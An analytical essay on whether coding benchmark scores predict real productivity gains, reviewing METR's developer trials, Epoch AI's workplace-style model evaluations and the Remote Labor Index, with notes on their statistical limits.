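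METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore no longer a sound figure to cite for AI's effect on experienced developers, and METR's finding doesn't provide a replacement. The finding also doesn't justify inferring hours saved from a pass rate, since that inference failed in 2025 for models with quite good scores.

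Developers greatly overestimated how much AI would help, but their expectations may still be useful for choosing suitable tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If that difference is real, developers had some idea of where AI would help most.

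The two trials provide only two points in time for testing whether benchmarks predict change. Pass rates rose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the second trial began, passed 12 more of METR's 95 tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. The effect on developers' time also improved, but many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so better harnesses may account for part of the improvement. The selection problems also make its size unknowable, so we can't use the trials to estimate how much working time the 12 extra passes saved.

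### Giving everybody AI

METR has since tried other methods. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. The two can differ because a developer with an agent may take on jobs that were previously not worth doing. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In its first trial, for example, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

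METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November in which nobody was asked to work without AI. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

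This design is much better suited than the original trial to studying how models rank. It compares models directly, and developers who love AI have no reason to decline to take part. But the pilot covers only one task, and its outcome is a running time, which a computer can measure, so the work resembles a benchmark more than an ordinary week of programming. That a newer model will beat an older one from the same company is also about the easiest ranking to predict. It is harder to predict which of two current models from different companies will do better, and the pilot doesn't test that.

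### Marking models like members of staff

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) examines whether a model could take over a job completely. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three tasks. The only real programming task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from those of the original, and some features were missing.

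The other two tasks were writing an article and publishing one on two websites, and the agents failed at both. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments on its article over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather start from scratch. Feedback often fixes flawed attempts in recorded coding sessions, but correcting an attempt can take longer than doing the work.

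Epoch then turned the idea into a regular evaluation. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

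Only the data tools are mainly a programming job. A research report or a pilot experiment may need some code to analyse data, but only as a step towards the result. Graphic design and data-centre research mostly test other abilities. An average over all 11 tasks therefore measures office work that includes coding, rather than coding specifically.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, score each output by the share of checklist items it satisfies. The checklist contains the criteria Epoch would use to judge a human employee's work, and Epoch would be content to automate a task at a score of 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

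### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The next round, in November, included newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Yet the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

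The index alone gave buyers no reason to prefer either model, although one was apparently much better at Epoch's own work. The index may be too broad to show this difference, because it also covers subjects such as mathematics. The ranking of the previous pair of models depended on which index was used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index but behind it, by 164 to 167, on a version limited to software engineering. The two had tied on Epoch's own tasks.

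The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible when the tasks range from graphics to programming. With 11 tasks, as in October, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Because the average includes tasks other than programming, it could also differ by 17 points between two models that program equally well.

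The marking may also be biased, because people at Epoch graded the work and Epoch also publishes the index. Graders who expected the top models on the index to do equally well would, if anything, have given those models more similar marks, so that kind of criterion contamination can't explain a gap between them. A preference for one model's style could explain a gap, and blind marking would be the way to rule out that preference.

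### Zero, 65 or 82 per cent

On the same results, every model scored 0% when only acceptable work counted, as with a pass rate, but the best model scored 82% when partial work counted. Neither number measures the share of Epoch's work that a model could take over.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation, since models may be satisfying the easier items on the checklist. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs had a person submitted it. Small shortfalls also compound across a checklist, as they do across FrontierCode's blockers. With ten independent items, a model that satisfies each 82% of the time will satisfy all ten only about 14% of the time, and at 65% per item the figure is just over 1%. A model's per-item score could therefore rise a lot with little change in how many tasks it completes, and its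 completion rate could then climb quickly as that score approached 100%.

Epoch's way of choosing tasks also pushes the number of successes towards zero. It removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, successes will stay rare even as models improve. The chart task is arguably the most direct evidence of useful work in the exercise, but it isn't included in the scores.

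Two Claude models met a lower standard, the level Epoch expects of a contractor, when they analysed a data centre. Those models might already be useful to an employer who normally sends such work out and checks the results, but not to one who wants to publish them unread.

The same changes in the task list make progress hard to measure. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly matches Fable 5.2, must have gained several points too. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Fable also gained 17 points at work, while Astra gained none there despite its higher index score. That would suggest the index predicts change poorly, but with so few tasks and one month between the rounds, it could also be noise.

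### Faults that a hidden test would miss

In the November round, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any benchmark that uses a language model to judge quality.

In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An automatic check might well have missed the mistake, because the code ran and produced results, but a colleague would have spotted it on reading the conclusion.

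In a graphic-design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but no written guidance on how much information was too much. It put too much information into one chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one from the same assignment.

All of this evidence comes from one small research organisation with high standards and unusual work. A company that mainly needs bug fixes in a web shop would use different tasks and might get a different ranking. Its staff could still use the same method, which requires only collecting a dozen of their own recent jobs and marking the results.

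### Comparisons across many models

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses human judgement to evaluate a wider range of work. Its Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that a paid professional has already completed, including work in architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. People compare the agent's version with the professional's, and count the project as automated if the agent's is at least as good. Like the benchmarks built from pull requests, the index starts with finished human work, but it doesn't need hidden tests.

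The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. Opus 4.8 was also ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode at its launch, but agreement on one pair of models is weak evidence. The index is also still a benchmark, with no client waiting for the agent's version, and much of the work isn't programming.

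None of these studies correlates coding benchmark scores with deployment outcomes across many models. METR's trials compare AI with no AI, or one model with another. Epoch tested only six models in each round. Cursor's comparison with live use covers a few more, but the published accounts don't give a correlation.

With 20 models, a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.92, which is narrow enough to be useful. A study could collect such data using the method from METR's pilot. For each task, ten people per model would work eight hours each, for a total of 1,600 hours. METR has paid developers $50 and $150 an hour, so wages would total $80,000 to $240,000 per task.
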